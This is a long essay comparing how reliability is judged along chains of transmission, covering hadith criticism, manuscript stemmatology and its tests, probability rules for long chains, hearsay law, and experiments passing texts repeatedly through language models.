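A critic could follow all these steps without asking whether the report was believable. The Mu'tazila, a school of Muslim rationalists, thought this absurd. In a story from one of their later books, the theologian al-Jubba'i accepts one hadith and rejects another with the same chain. In the rejected hadith, Adam wins an argument with Moses by saying that God had willed his disobedience, which contradicts the Mu'tazili belief in free will. Al-Jubba'i says the Qur'an, the consensus of Muslims and reason all show this hadith to be false.

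Hadith critics feared that this principle would let people reject anything the Prophet had said that didn't suit them. They valued the chain because it was supposed to settle what he had said without relying on anyone's opinion of the text. If a perfect chain could carry a false text, the rationalists would be right and the whole method would be unreliable. So when critics met a text they couldn't accept, they assumed the chain was faulty and looked for the person responsible.

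*How We Know Early Ḥadīth Critics Did Matn Criticism* (Brown, 2008) collects fifteen cases from the ninth and tenth centuries in which the objection to the text is still visible. In one, al-Bukhari discusses the transmitter Muhammad ibn Fada', who had reported that the Prophet forbade people to break up Muslim coins in circulation. Al-Bukhari quotes an older scholar, Sulayman ibn Harb, who pointed out that there were no such coins in the Prophet's time. Al-Hajjaj, a governor of Iraq who died in 714, minted them later. Sulayman also accused Ibn Fada' of selling alcohol. The anachronism was one piece of evidence against the transmitter, though a modern historian would reject the report on that basis alone. The hadith nevertheless appears in the collections of Abu Dawud and Ibn Majah, two of the six that Sunnis value most.

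Al-Bukhari also rejected a prediction that the signs of the Day of Judgment would come after the year 200 of the Islamic calendar, because the 200 years had passed and none had appeared. Muslim objected to a man who valued five different chapters of the Qur'an at a quarter of the book each. When someone asked the scholar Ibn al-Mubarak about a hadith that seventy prophets had blessed lentils, he said that not even one had, since lentils cause bloating, and then asked who had narrated the hadith.

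Brown argues that there were many more than fifteen cases, and that the critics recorded the others as faults in the chain. From the twelfth century, Sunni scholars wrote books of forged hadith in which they objected more and more openly to the content. Brown checked how many of these hadith had already appeared in earlier books on weak transmitters. He found 95 of the 100 he sampled from the oldest surviving book of forgeries, and 62 percent of the 50 he sampled from the first such book to rely entirely on content.

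The overlap shows that later scholars found the earlier books a good place to look for bad hadith. It is weaker evidence of why the earlier critics included those hadith. Brown partly acknowledges this when he says his argument assumes that critics in different centuries found the same things unacceptable. He also gives no comparable figure for hadith that nobody later rejected, so it is hard to judge how high 62 percent is.

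If he is right, some of the grades mean less than they seem to. A critic might have called a man weak because he disliked what the man reported. A later scholar who rejected the report because the man was weak would be arguing in a circle, with no way of knowing it.

### Chains that grew backwards

In 1889–90 the Hungarian scholar Ignaz Goldziher wrote that Muslim critics had "no feeling for even the crudest anachronisms" as long as the chain was correct. The coins and the five quarters show that he exaggerated. But later historians raised the more serious question of whether the early part of the chains was real.

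Joseph Schacht, in *The Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* (1950), argued that chains grew backwards. A rule might begin as the opinion of an eighth-century jurist. His followers would attribute it to an older authority, then to a Companion and finally to the Prophet, because citing a higher authority won more arguments. Schacht relied heavily on arguments from silence, inferring that a hadith did not yet exist if jurists disputed a point it would have settled and nobody cited it. Al-Daraqutni's eleven volumes on mistakes had covered this kind of misattribution, but he thought it happened to some hadith, while Schacht thought most legal hadith had originated this way.

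Schacht also noticed that all the chains of a report, drawn in a single diagram, usually converge on one person, the common link, who lived some generations after the Prophet. A single line typically runs from the Prophet to the common link, with one Companion telling one student, who tells one more. After the common link, the lines spread out to many students and collectors.

Gautier Juynboll, a Dutch historian who studied such diagrams for decades, found the single line suspicious. If the Prophet had said something, it would be odd for each person who knew it to tell only one other for a century, and for somebody then to tell many. Juynboll thought the common link had put the saying into circulation and supplied the earlier names himself. He did not accept every apparent common link, because later people could invent chains that bypassed the real one and met at somebody earlier. He had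 more confidence in a common link if several of that person's students also had several students who passed the report on.

Harald Motzki, a German historian, interpreted the same diagrams differently. He argued that the common links were often the first people to collect and teach hadith systematically, and that a teacher might well name only the one person who gave him the report. The single line would then show how teachers cited their sources and wouldn't suggest invention.

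In 1996 Motzki and Gregor Schoeler independently published a way of testing whether the lines after a common link are genuine. Motzki called it isnad-cum-matn analysis, because it uses the chain and the text together. The historian gathers every surviving version of a report, draws the chains and compares the texts word by word. People change a story a little when they retell it, and their students inherit the changes. Versions that share a teacher should therefore have wording in common that other versions lack. If someone copied a text and invented a new chain for it, the text will still resemble the version he copied. Editors of manuscripts use shared copying errors in much the same way.

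### The creation of the intellect

Little, in *When God Created the Intellect*, applied this test to a hadith that seems well supported. In the hadith, God creates the Intellect and tells it to come forward, and it comes. He tells it to go back, and it goes. Then He says that He has created nothing better, or nothing dearer to Him. Some of the hadith's chains go back to the Prophet through various Companions, and others stop at scholars of the next two generations. Little grouped the versions by the person where their chains meet.

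| Where the chains meet | Who is supposed to have said it | What the wording shows |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Fadl, Basra | The Prophet, through Abu Hurayra | The versions resemble each other |
| Al-Walid, Kufa and Baghdad | The Prophet, through the Companion Abu Umama | The versions resemble each other |
| Abu Umama | The Prophet | The two versions resemble other families more than each other |
| Al-Hasan, Basra | Al-Hasan himself or the Prophet | Two of the three versions match |
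| Al-Ala', Kufa | The Shiite imam al-Baqir | All three versions are close, but one has clear alterations |
| The Prophet | The Prophet | The versions have no distinctive wording in common |

The two texts attributed to Abu Umama don't fit their chains. Two separate chains lead back to him, a Companion, so judging by the chains alone he looks like a very early common link. If both texts came from him, they should be closest to each other, but one is closest to a version attributed to another Shiite imam, Ja'far al-Sadiq, and the other is closest to al-Fadl's. Little concludes that at best people mixed the versions heavily and at worst someone invented a chain.

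The same is true of the versions attributed to the Prophet. In al-Fadl's version, God tells the Intellect to go back and then to come forward, as in a version attributed to the Companion Ibn Abbas. The other versions attributed to the Prophet reverse this order. They also differ in many other details, and each difference links them to versions attributed to somebody else.

The wording supports al-Fadl as a real common link, since two lines lead to him and their texts match, but it leaves some doubt. One line runs through Sufyan al-Thawri, a hugely popular teacher, and only his nephew reports the story from him. The nephew may have heard it at home, or he may have copied it from the other line and put his uncle's name on it. Little applied the old critics' argument that a famous teacher's other students ought to have known the report, and he ended up less sure of al-Fadl than of the student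 on the other line.

The versions are too alike for several people to have made them up independently, so Little asked who was most likely to have been first. As the Prophet's words came to outrank everyone else's, people had a motive to move a saying from a later scholar up to him, but not the reverse. The versions attributed to later scholars are therefore probably older. Nearly all the chains name early sources in Medina, but every version reached later collectors through Iraqis, except one that came through Syrians. If several people in Medina had been telling the story, it is strange that Iraqis preserved nearly every version.

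This leaves al-Hasan al-Basri as the earliest person to whom Little can plausibly trace the story. One of the two matching versions presents it as al-Hasan's own words, and in the other he attributes it to the Prophet. In the third version, al-Hasan says several Companions told him they had it from the Prophet. That version came through Dawud ibn al-Muhabbar, who had put new chains on the forged notebook about reason. Little calls the attribution to al-Hasan tentative because it rests on two single lines of transmission. Douglas Crow, who wrote his 1996 doctoral thesis on the subject, thinks scholars in Medina also told the story and that it grew out of pre-Islamic wisdom sayings.

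The medieval critics had come close to the same answer without comparing wording in this way. Most Sunni critics rejected the versions attributed to the Prophet, and in the eleventh century al-Bayhaqi said that the words were al-Hasan's. But al-Suyuti accepted a version attributed to the Prophet, even though its chain skipped the Companions, because he thought the rest of the chain was good. The Shiite scholar Majlisi, who died in 1699, was the least accurate. Of al-Ala's three versions, he accepted the one with the obvious alterations as authentic and rated as weak the one that seems to preserve al-Ala's text perfectly.

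### Did the criticism work?

The agreement between Little and the Sunni critics is encouraging, but this was a fairly easy case for them. The story was popular with Shiites and other groups the critics considered heretics, so the critics had reasons to doubt it apart from its chains. The case also tests only a hadith that they rejected, while historians disagree most about the ones they accepted.

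Defenders can point out that the critics had far more evidence than anyone has now. The critics were also strictest about the hadith that mattered most to them. Ibn Hanbal said he was strict about chains for hadith on what is lawful and forbidden, and lax about chains for those on the merits of good deeds, so it would be unfair to judge the method by pious stories. Forgery is also hard to believe when the differences in wording among many versions match their chains. People in different cities would have had to invent chains and then make small changes to their texts to match, centuries before anyone thought of checking.

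Motzki also examined 3,810 chains in a large collection by the Yemeni scholar Abd al-Razzaq. One teacher, Ma'mar, supplied 32 percent of them, three others supplied 29, 22 and 4 percent, and some ninety people supplied the rest. The shares were similarly uneven among the teachers' own sources. Motzki thought that a forger would have produced a more regular pattern and concluded that the material was generally authentic.

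This argument has not held up as well as the comparison of wording. Juynboll objected that a result about a whole collection doesn't show that any single hadith in it is genuine. Paul Gledhill reasoned that if two collectors drew on the same early scholar, their chains through him should look alike, but in the case he checked they differed considerably. Pavel Pavlovitch, in Sijpesteijn and Adang, adds that every sizeable body of hadith he has examined is uneven in the same way. Until someone finds one without this unevenness, historians can't use it to tell genuine material from forged.

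In Pavlovitch's own example, a strict test confirmed only a later source than the one the chains name. Al-Zuhri is supposed to have said that he and his colleagues disliked writing down knowledge until the rulers forced them to. All the chains meet at al-Zuhri, but when Pavlovitch examined them one by one, he could be confident of only one common link, Abd al-Razzaq, who got the statement from Ma'mar and lived two generations after al-Zuhri. Pavlovitch thinks parts of the statement may be older. A second group of chains runs through Sufyan ibn Uyayna, but no Meccan transmits the statement from him, although he was Mecca's best-known scholar. In one version Sufyan says only that "they told us" the statement from al-Zuhri, without naming them.

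The sceptics' best argument is that people had the strongest motive to fill in the earliest names in a chain when nobody was left who could contradict them. Chains came into general use decades after the Prophet's death, and the pressure to have one that reached him was greatest around the year 800, when his sayings were becoming decisive in law. The critics' main safeguard was a second chain, but a forger would have tried to provide that too. Even Brown, who defends the critics' intelligence, accepts that the collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim are full of anachronistic reports that grew out of later quarrels. He says historians cannot explain why the two men rejected one such report and accepted another.

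Muslim legal theorists held that a hadith with only a few chains was very probably authentic but not certain to be, and that this was enough for making law. Admirers of the method sometimes claim more for it.

Nobody has found a way to test the single line between the Prophet and the common link. Isnad-cum-matn analysis rarely takes a report back to within sixty years of the events, and it can't be used on most hadith because too few versions survive. Where it works, it can show that the common link, such as a teacher in Basra or Medina, told a story in roughly the words that survive, but not whether the story was true or where he got it. To check that, a historian would need at least two independent lines from before the teacher's time, and if those existed, the teacher would not be the common link.

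## How do editors of manuscripts trace errors to their source?

Hadith scholars had a recorded chain of transmission to question, but scribes who copied a Latin satire or a French romance seldom noted whose copy they had used. An editor therefore usually starts with manuscripts that disagree and no record of how they are related, and works out the relationships from the mistakes in them.

The method's central idea is that only shared errors show which copies belong together. The method is usually named after Karl Lachmann, a German classicist who died in 1851, although he contributed little to this idea. According to Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020), the French medievalist Gaston Paris was the first to apply the idea systematically, in 1872. Paul Maas, another German classicist, set the method out as a strict procedure in 1927.

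The editor compares all the copies word by word and lists the places where they differ. Among these, the editor looks for errors that two scribes were unlikely to make separately and that a later scribe could not have corrected by guessing. Copies that share such an error must have had a common ancestor that contained it. The editor uses these shared errors to sort the copies into groups, and the groups into larger groups, producing a family tree called the stemma. The editor then discards any copy made from another surviving copy and uses the rest to reconstruct their latest common ancestor, the archetype.

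### Five copies and three errors

Suppose a chronicle originally read, "In the year of the flood the abbot sold the mill to Odo and the meadow to Odo's brother, and bought a bell cast in Ghent." Five copies survive.

| Copy | Opening | Sale | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | In the year of the flood | Mill to Odo, meadow to his brother | A bell cast in Ghent |
| B | In the year of the flood | Mill to Odo, meadow to his brother | A bell cast in Ghent |
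| C | In the year of the flood | Mill to Odo's brother | A belt lost in Kent |
| D | Missing | Mill to Odo, meadow to his brother | A belt lost in Kent |
| E | Missing | Mill to Odo, meadow to his brother | A belt lost in Kent |

Two scribes are unlikely to have independently turned a bell cast in Ghent into a belt lost in Kent, so C, D and E must go back to one copy that had this error. That copy, which we can call X, is lost. It can't be C, because C's scribe skipped from the first "Odo" to the second and left out the meadow, which D and E still have. It can't be D or E, because they lack the flood, which C has. An editor can still recover X's wording by taking the flood from C, the meadow from D and the belt from both.

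The errors that D and E share don't show whether either scribe copied the other. But if a worm has eaten the word "mill" in D and E has a blank there, E's scribe was copying D. The editor can then discard E, since everything in it is either already in D or a new mistake. The blank also satisfies Maas's rule that a derived copy must repeat all the significant errors of its source and add at least one of its own. Physical clues like this are very useful when two copies are nearly identical. One scribe of Euripides mistook a speck of straw on the page he was copying for a punctuation mark and reproduced it. The straw came off only in 1960, under a scholar's lamp. Editors keep a derived copy, however, if its source has since lost pages.

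A and B agree everywhere, but this doesn't show that they form a pair, because all they share is the original text, which any careful scribe could have preserved. They may each come straight from the archetype, B's scribe may have copied A, or both scribes may have used some other lost copy. To pair them, the editor would need to find a mistake they share. Even Gaston Paris got this wrong when he wrote that if four copies regularly split two against two, each pair must have its own lost ancestor. If one pair has the original readings, the editor has evidence of a relationship only for the other pair.

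If A, B and X each came separately from the archetype, two of the three have the bell, so the editor adopts the majority reading. If A and B share a lost parent, the count is one against one, and the editor has to choose. The choice is easy when the alternative is a lost belt, but much harder if one side has "great bell" and the other "old bell". Counting all five copies would give the wrong answer, because three have the belt.

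Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius, which Paolo Chiesa discusses in Roelli's handbook, survives in three main manuscripts. Two of them have the senseless *actibus* where the third has *ac talibus* ("and such"), so editors group those two together. All three have some form of *fama* ("fame") where Seneca must have written *faba* ("bean"), part of the name of a low kind of comedy. The mistake was therefore already in the archetype, and scholars could restore *faba* only by conjecture. Comparing versions leads back only to the point where the lines of copying meet, as with the common link of a hadith. Every copy also lacks a large passage between chapters 7 and 8, which no one can restore.

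The method also looks circular, because editors need to know the original reading to recognise an error, yet they use errors to find the original reading. In practice they start with the obvious mistakes, draw a rough stemma and revise both as they go. In the 1920s Henri Quentin, a Benedictine editing the Latin Bible, proposed grouping copies by all their differences and deciding only afterwards which readings were errors. The resulting tree has no root, so it shows which copies are close to each other but not where the archetype belongs.

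### Late copies and hard words

A recent manuscript isn't necessarily worse than an old one, because its reliability depends on how much went wrong between the archetype and the copy. In the invented chronicle, A could be a fifteenth-century copy of the archetype and C a tenth-century copy of X, and A would still be better. Editors used to favour the oldest manuscript, but they now accept this point, which the Italian classicist Giorgio Pasquali argued at length in 1934.

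If an editor knows only the ages of two copies, the older is still more likely to be accurate, because there was less time for other scribes to recopy the text before it was made. A late copy's good readings may also be a scribe's lucky guesses. Seneca's satire survives in about forty later copies by Renaissance humanists, who altered the text freely and often combined several manuscripts. Modern editors mostly leave these copies out of the stemma.

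The other rule is that when two readings of a word have equal support, the editor prefers the harder one, because scribes replace odd words with familiar ones more often than the reverse. Medieval scribes, for example, all knew the word for fame but had never heard of the bean comedy. Gianfranco Contini, a scholar of Romance languages, extended the rule to places where the copies have many different readings. He reasoned that a difficult word probably lay behind them all, and that it might survive in only one copy or in none.

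A tired scribe can also produce a hard reading by accident. *Actibus* is harder than *ac talibus*, but it is wrong. The rule of preferring the harder reading therefore applies only when that reading makes good sense in the author's language, and editors can disagree about how much sense a strange phrase makes.

### Copies with more than one parent

So far every scribe has used a single source. Contamination means that a scribe mixed readings from two or more. Suppose C's scribe was copying X but also consulted A, and changed the belt back to a bell. That change removed the only evidence that C came from X, so the editor will take C for an independent copy. Wherever C and D repeat some less obvious mistake of X's, two separate branches will seem to support it.

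The problem is worse when the scribe is more skilled. A scribe who compared two manuscripts and always took the better reading would leave a text with no visible errors. Chiesa points out that such a copy may look like the best one, although it is the least useful for working out the manuscripts' family tree.

A tree cannot represent mixing because its groups can be nested or separate but cannot overlap. If C shares one error with D and another with A, the two groups overlap in C, so no tree can include both. Maas concluded that "no specific has yet been discovered against contamination", meaning no remedy. In 1973 the classicist Martin West called contamination "a normal state of affairs". If both were right, the strict method fails for a great many texts. It would also fail for many AI models. EngGPT2, for example, learned from the outputs of both Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, so it is a mixed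 copy from the start.

Some kinds of mixing are easier to handle than Maas suggested. A scribe might finish a book from a different manuscript because the first was incomplete or hard to read. The editor can then treat the part copied from each source as a separate copy. Paolo Trovato, a contributor to the handbook, and a colleague found such switches in more than 15 percent of the manuscripts of Dante's *Commedia*. A sudden change in the pattern of ordinary agreements between copies is a better clue to a switch than significant errors, which are often too rare to reveal one. If two copies share a significant error at line 100 and another at line 1,200, the editor may not notice that one scribe used a different source from line 600 to line 900.

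Jacques Froger, who revised Quentin's method in 1968, suggested finding a mixed copy's main source by counting its agreements with each group of manuscripts. For a copy that agreed with one group 15 times and with a conflicting group once, he put the probability that the first group was the main source at 15/16, or 94 percent. This treats all agreements as equally good evidence, which they rarely are.

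Programs borrowed from biology can draw a network, in which a copy may connect to several groups. Jurczak (2026), in *Testing stemmata against the evidence*, tried one such program on 54 manuscripts of a Latin account of the martyrdom of Donatus of Arezzo. The network contained 10 of the 12 families that the text's editor had identified, but only 8 remained once Jurczak reduced it to a tree. A tangle in a network shows only that the groupings conflict. Scribes may have combined readings from several manuscripts or made the same change by coincidence.

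Roelli, in *On the Usability of Available Digital Tools for Reconstructive Textual Editing*, is less hopeful about networks, because the programs tend to add a line for any chance agreement in spelling. He recommends removing the mixed copies, drawing a tree of the others and adding the mixed ones by hand. This worked fairly well for a Latin translation of an astrological work, where the program found both main groups. But an editor has to identify the mixed copies first, and in that tradition most copies are mixed. With a medical handbook, adding the mixed layer of a single manuscript distorted the whole tree, including groups unrelated to that manuscript.

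Editors of the Greek New Testament, which survives in thousands of heavily mixed copies, use the coherence-based genealogical method. Gerd Mink developed it at the Institute for New Testament Textual Research in Münster. At each place where the copies differ, the editors draw a stemma of the readings alone, with an arrow from each reading to any that arose from it. A program then compares every pair of copies. If P and Q differ in 100 places, and P has the earlier reading in 70 of them and Q in 30, P's text is a possible ancestor of Q's. Q may have several possible ancestors, so mixing no longer makes the analysis impossible. The method can also reveal coincidences. If two copies share a reading that none of their closest relatives has, the reading probably arose twice.

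This method recovers the general direction in which the text developed, but not which manuscript a scribe copied. It also depends on the editors' decisions about which readings came first. The editors revise those decisions after seeing the results, so the circularity that bothered Quentin remains.

### Bédier's forest

An editor can settle most disagreements between manuscripts by majority when the stemma has three branches at the top, but not when it has two. In 1928 Joseph Bédier reported that 105 of the 110 stemmata of French texts he had collected had only two. He suspected that editors unconsciously wanted to stay free to choose between readings, and so kept merging families of manuscripts until two were left.

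Bédier had himself drawn a stemma of this kind in 1890, for the *Lai de l'Ombre*, a short medieval poem that survives in seven manuscripts. Paris replied with a three-branched one. By 1913 Bédier had given up reconstructing the original, and he advised editors to print one good manuscript and correct only its glaring errors.

The usual reply is that most manuscripts have been lost, including whole branches of the family tree. Vincenzo Guidi and Trovato tested this on the family tree of a sixteenth-century printed book, which had three main branches and some thirty editions. Removing 10 to 30 percent of the editions at random changed little. When they removed 70 percent or more, the tree lost its thinner branches and ended up with two main branches in at least 60 percent of cases.

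Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, simulated how manuscripts are copied and lost. In their model, each manuscript has a fixed chance of being copied and a fixed chance of disappearing in any three-month period. Copying stops after 250 years, and for another 250 years manuscripts can only disappear. The researchers ran 10,000 traditions for each pair of rates and drew the stemma of the survivors. At the rates that best matched the French tales of Charlemagne and Arthur, 60 to 64 percent of the stemmata had two branches, even though the simulation involved no editorial bias.

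We should therefore normally expect two branches. Camps and colleagues say that this resolves Bédier's paradox, but the share with two branches among their 117 real stemmata was higher, at 77 percent. *Lost Manuscripts and Extinct Texts (2022)* gives a range of 70 to 83 percent for later counts. In two series of the *Monumenta Germaniae Historica*, a German collection of historical sources, Jurczak found that 90 of 94 stemmata with a clear top division had two branches. Three editors drew 70 of these, so the figure may partly reflect their habits.

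Jurczak offers another explanation. If three scribes copy the same manuscript, two of them will sooner or later make the same slip, or one will change a word that the others keep. Either way, two copies now agree against the third, and nothing else contradicts the pairing. An editor who accepts every group that nothing contradicts will turn three branches into two. This would happen even if no manuscripts were lost and the editor had no wish for freedom. It would be a fault in the method, though not the one Bédier suspected. Jurczak proposes accepting a group only if it has more support than coincidence would produce.

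Jurczak also checked whether the variant readings that editors printed gave any support to the top divisions in their stemmas. Of fourteen texts in the *Monumenta*, the readings supported the division in four, contradicted it in four and left it undecided in six. They supported the smaller groups lower down much better. For a history of the Goths that Theodor Mommsen edited in 1882, the readings confirmed his three groups of manuscripts but cast doubt on two other points in his stemma. Jurczak then looked at a modern edition and found that its editor had changed the stemma at the same two points.

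The *Lai de l'Ombre* is the clearest example of how editors can be surer of which copies belong together than of where the archetype joins the tree. Jurczak counted the places where copies depart together from Bédier's printed text and found strong support for pairing C with G (176 places), D with E (41) and A with B (38). Paris had proposed grouping D with F, which share only 13 such departures. But Bédier's division into two branches and Quentin's later division into three fit the same tree equally well. They differ only in where the archetype joins it, which depends on which readings the editor believes are original. Bédier was right to distrust the top of the tree, but his doubts don't justify abandoning the rest of it.

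### Tests with a known answer

No one knows the true stemma, or family tree of copies, of a medieval text, so researchers have had volunteers copy texts by hand and recorded who copied whom. *Parzival* is an English text of 957 words in 21 copies, and *Notre Besoin* is a French text of 1,029 words in 13. The largest test, *Heinrichi*, uses a text in old Finnish. Merivuori and Roos explain in *Some Observations on the Applicability of Normalized Compression Distance to Stemmatology* that volunteers made 67 copies of it, and that the organisers hid 30 and cut pieces out of others to imitate real losses. Some copies also combine more than one source.

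The organisers scored each program's tree of the 37 remaining copies by taking the copies three at a time and checking whether the tree correctly showed which of two copies was closer to the third. Guessing scores about 50 percent, and the best method scored 76. Merivuori and Roos examined a program that scored only 53. It treated two texts as similar if compressing them together saved a lot of space, and it tended to group copies just because they were missing the same passages. When the researchers filled the gaps with words drawn at random from the other copies, the score rose to 61.

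Jurczak reran about ten methods on *Heinrichi* with another way of scoring, so his results are not comparable with the 76 percent.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Joining the most similar copies step by step | 67.9 |
| Automatic weighting of likely significant errors | 68.6 |
| Network reduced to a tree | 71.8 |
| Tree that needs the fewest changes | 81.7 |
| Best-supported set of groups that fit together | 79.1–82.3 |
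| Semstem, a program designed for manuscripts | 81.1–83.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, a language model | 83.3 |

The method closest to Lachmann's came near the bottom. This result doesn't quite count against editors, because the program identified errors by their distribution, without using the text's meaning. When Roelli used the same program on the astrological text, its two top-scoring "errors" were trivial differences that any scribe could have reversed.

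Claude Fable 5.2 drew a good tree but justified it less well. Jurczak checked 306 pieces of evidence that eight language models had cited for their groupings. Only 41 percent were readings that the whole group shared and no other copy had. An editor who used such a tree would have to find the evidence again.

Programs that measure only how much texts differ cannot find the archetype's place in the tree, because the difference between two texts is the same whichever came first. Biologists solve this problem by adding a distant relative to the tree, such as a shrew when the tree is of primates. Editors rarely have an equivalent for a text, although they can sometimes use an early translation.

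Hoenen (2015), in *Lachmannian Archetype Reconstruction for Ancient Manuscript Corpora*, tested the last step of the method, recovering the original wording. He built trees for *Parzival* and *Notre Besoin* with software from biology, and they scored 51 and 55 percent on the scale where guessing gets about 50. He then worked up each tree, giving every lost copy the reading most common among its direct descendants. This produced the right word in 88 percent of the places where the *Parzival* copies differed and 94 percent for *Notre Besoin*, compared with 38 and 49 percent for choosing at random. Taking the most common word among all the copies, without using the tree, did about as well, at 87 and 95 percent.

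The trees were nearly worthless, but this made no difference because in most places the majority of volunteers had kept the original word. Hoenen leaves open whether this holds for historical texts. It would not hold for the abbot's chronicle, because most of its surviving copies descend from the copy with the belt.

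## How much reliability survives a long chain?

A reader can correct errors in the abbot's chronicle by comparing copies, but often a reader has only one chain and must decide how far to trust its output. Suppose a message passes through ten people, each of whom repeats it correctly 90 percent of the time. Three common rules give very different estimates of the whole chain's reliability.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
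|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | The lowest of the ten figures | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.9¹⁰ | 0.35 |
| Yes-or-no errors, which can cancel | (1 + 0.8¹⁰)/2 | 0.55 |

The weakest-link rule gives a chain the grade of its least reliable member, however good the others are. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) explains that hadith critics graded chains of transmitters this way. The rule is a sensible way to sort reports into classes. For ten people who are each 0.90 reliable, it gives 0.90, which is correct as a probability only if all ten would fail on the same messages. Ten copies of one model might come close to that, because they would all fail on the same rare word. If people make unrelated mistakes, the chain is less reliable than its worst member and gets less reliable as it grows, but the rule gives a chain of two hundred the same grade as a chain of two.

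George Hooper, an English clergyman, set out the multiplication rule in an essay on testimony in 1699. If mistakes are independent, the chance that nobody made one is 0.35. That is also roughly the chance that a date or a sum of money arrives intact, because there are so many possible wrong values that a second mistake will rarely restore the right one. The rule underestimates reliability if mistakes tend to occur together, or if somebody along the way knows enough to correct them. It also gives only the chance that the message arrives as sent, not the chance that the original was true.

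For the third rule, suppose the message is whether a bridge is open, so that each mistake reverses it and two mistakes cancel out. If the message is right with probability p when it reaches someone, it is right with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) when that person passes it on. The probability is 0.9 after one person, 0.82 after two and 0.55 after ten, and it keeps approaching 0.5. A 0.55 chance of being right about the bridge is much less useful than a 0.35 chance of being right about a six-digit number, because a coin toss would be right about the bridge half the time, while a guess at the number would almost certainly be wrong.

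All three answers depend on the 90 percent figure, which is hard to estimate. Hawramani (2019), in *Mathematical Hadith Verification With Information Theory*, multiplies a hadith's reliability by 60 percent at every link, so six links would leave less than 5 percent. He chose 60 percent partly because it spreads the scores out usefully and agrees with educated intuition, so the scores may rank hadith sensibly but aren't measured probabilities.

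### Copies of copies in court

John Locke argued in 1690, without any arithmetic, that testimony gets weaker with each step away from the original truth. He noted that English courts accepted an attested copy of a record as proof but refused a copy of a copy, however credible the witnesses. He also complained that some people thought an old claim more certain because many later writers had repeated it. Locke was counting steps rather than years, which fits the editors' discovery that a recent manuscript may be a good one.

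Modern American courts are more lenient about copies, but they still examine each step when one person reports what another said. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone offers as evidence that it is true. Courts generally exclude it, with exceptions for kinds of statement that lawmakers considered trustworthy, such as routine business records and what patients tell doctors to get treatment. Under Rule 805 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, hearsay within hearsay is admissible only if each layer separately qualifies for an exception.

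Suppose a nurse writes in a patient's chart that the patient said she had hurt her back falling off a ladder. The chart can be admitted as evidence as a business record, and the patient's words as a statement made for treatment. If she added that a neighbour had told her the ladder was defective, the neighbour's remark would need its own exception to the hearsay rule and probably wouldn't have one. Similarly, in *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), New York's highest court excluded a policeman's accident report because the bystanders who spoke to him had no duty to be accurate, even though he had a duty to record what they said.

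Raja calls Rule 805 a legal weakest-link principle, and it does share that principle's main limitation. The rule excludes a statement if any layer of hearsay fails to qualify, but it admits a statement with five barely qualifying layers as easily as a statement with one. The jury then has to decide whether five layers are too many.

The equivalent of an isnad for physical evidence is the chain of custody, the record of everyone who held an exhibit between its seizure and the trial. The Supreme Court noted in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) that gaps in the chain normally affect the weight of evidence rather than its admissibility. To have an exhibit admitted, a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. Judges tend to be stricter about a bag of white powder than about a gun with a serial number, because nobody would notice if someone had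 swapped the powder.

Hadith critics had good reason to be stricter than courts are about gaps in a chain of transmission. A court still has the exhibit and can question the people who handled it, while the critics had only the words, and most of the witnesses were dead. Gaps also matter more for text on the web than for an exhibit like a gun, because text, like a powder, usually can't be traced to its source by inspection.

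### What a transmitter can add

Information theory sets a limit that applies however good or bad the links are. Let X be the original, Y the version a transmitter receives and Z the version he passes on. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, is the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. This is the data-processing inequality. In words, someone who sees only the previous version cannot add information about the original. He can shorten it, translate it or make it easier to read, but he can't recover what has already gone. If the bridge was equally likely to be open or closed, the original message carried one bit of information. After one person about 0.53 of a bit is left, and after ten less than 0.01.

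Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, apply another form of the inequality to a model that repeatedly rewrites its own output. Let P stand for one round of rewriting, and let A and B be two probability distributions over starting sentences. Then

D(AP ‖ BP) ≤ D(A ‖ B)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two distributions are. Rewriting can make two sources harder to tell apart, but never easier.

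The condition "only through Y" often fails because the transmitter already knows something about the subject. Scholars could restore Seneca's bean comedy, for example, because they knew about it from outside the manuscripts. If W is what the transmitter already knows, the limit becomes I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y, W), so Z can contain more information about X than Y did. But prior knowledge also caused the original mistake, when a scribe wrote the word he expected.

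A language model that restates a text can correct errors or introduce them. Given a text that dates the start of the French Revolution to 1798, a model may well change the date to 1789. This helps a reader who wants to know about France, but a reader who wants to know what the original text said can no longer tell whether it had the right date. If the text was about an obscure revolt that began in 1798, the model could make the same change and introduce an error. So a chain of models may become more accurate about well-known facts while losing information about the original text.

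### Passing text through models

Researchers have tested how much of a text survives by having models play the children's game of telephone, in which each player repeats what the previous one said. The models' weights stay the same throughout, so these experiments differ from retraining models on their own output.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, translate short English texts into another language and back a hundred times. In one story, a lorry driver had to pay a fine after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After a hundred trips through Thai, it had become a story in which a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each version by comparing its facts with the original. News stories lost accuracy roughly five times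 as fast through Thai as through French. In the hardest test, each round went through four languages, with one of the two models chosen at random for each translation. After ten rounds, the factual accuracy score had fallen to about 5 percent.

One of their experiments is relevant to the weakest-link rule. Accuracy on the Thai route fell by an average of 0.018 per round with Llama alone, 0.038 with Mistral alone and 0.035 when the two shared the work at random. The mixed chain therefore lost accuracy almost as fast as Mistral alone. But the margins of error are wide enough that its true rate of loss could be halfway between those of the two models.

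In another experiment, multiplying the same survival rate at every step predicts the losses poorly. For *Lost Before Translation* (2026), Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a 195-word news story about a library renovation and marked 26 details in it. They passed it through a chain of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, each of which was given only the previous version, and ran the whole chain 100 times. On average, 8.8 details (34 percent) survived. The number had already fallen to about nine after 20 steps and hardly changed afterwards. A constant survival rate with the same final result would be about 98.9 percent per step, which would have left 21 details after 20 steps.

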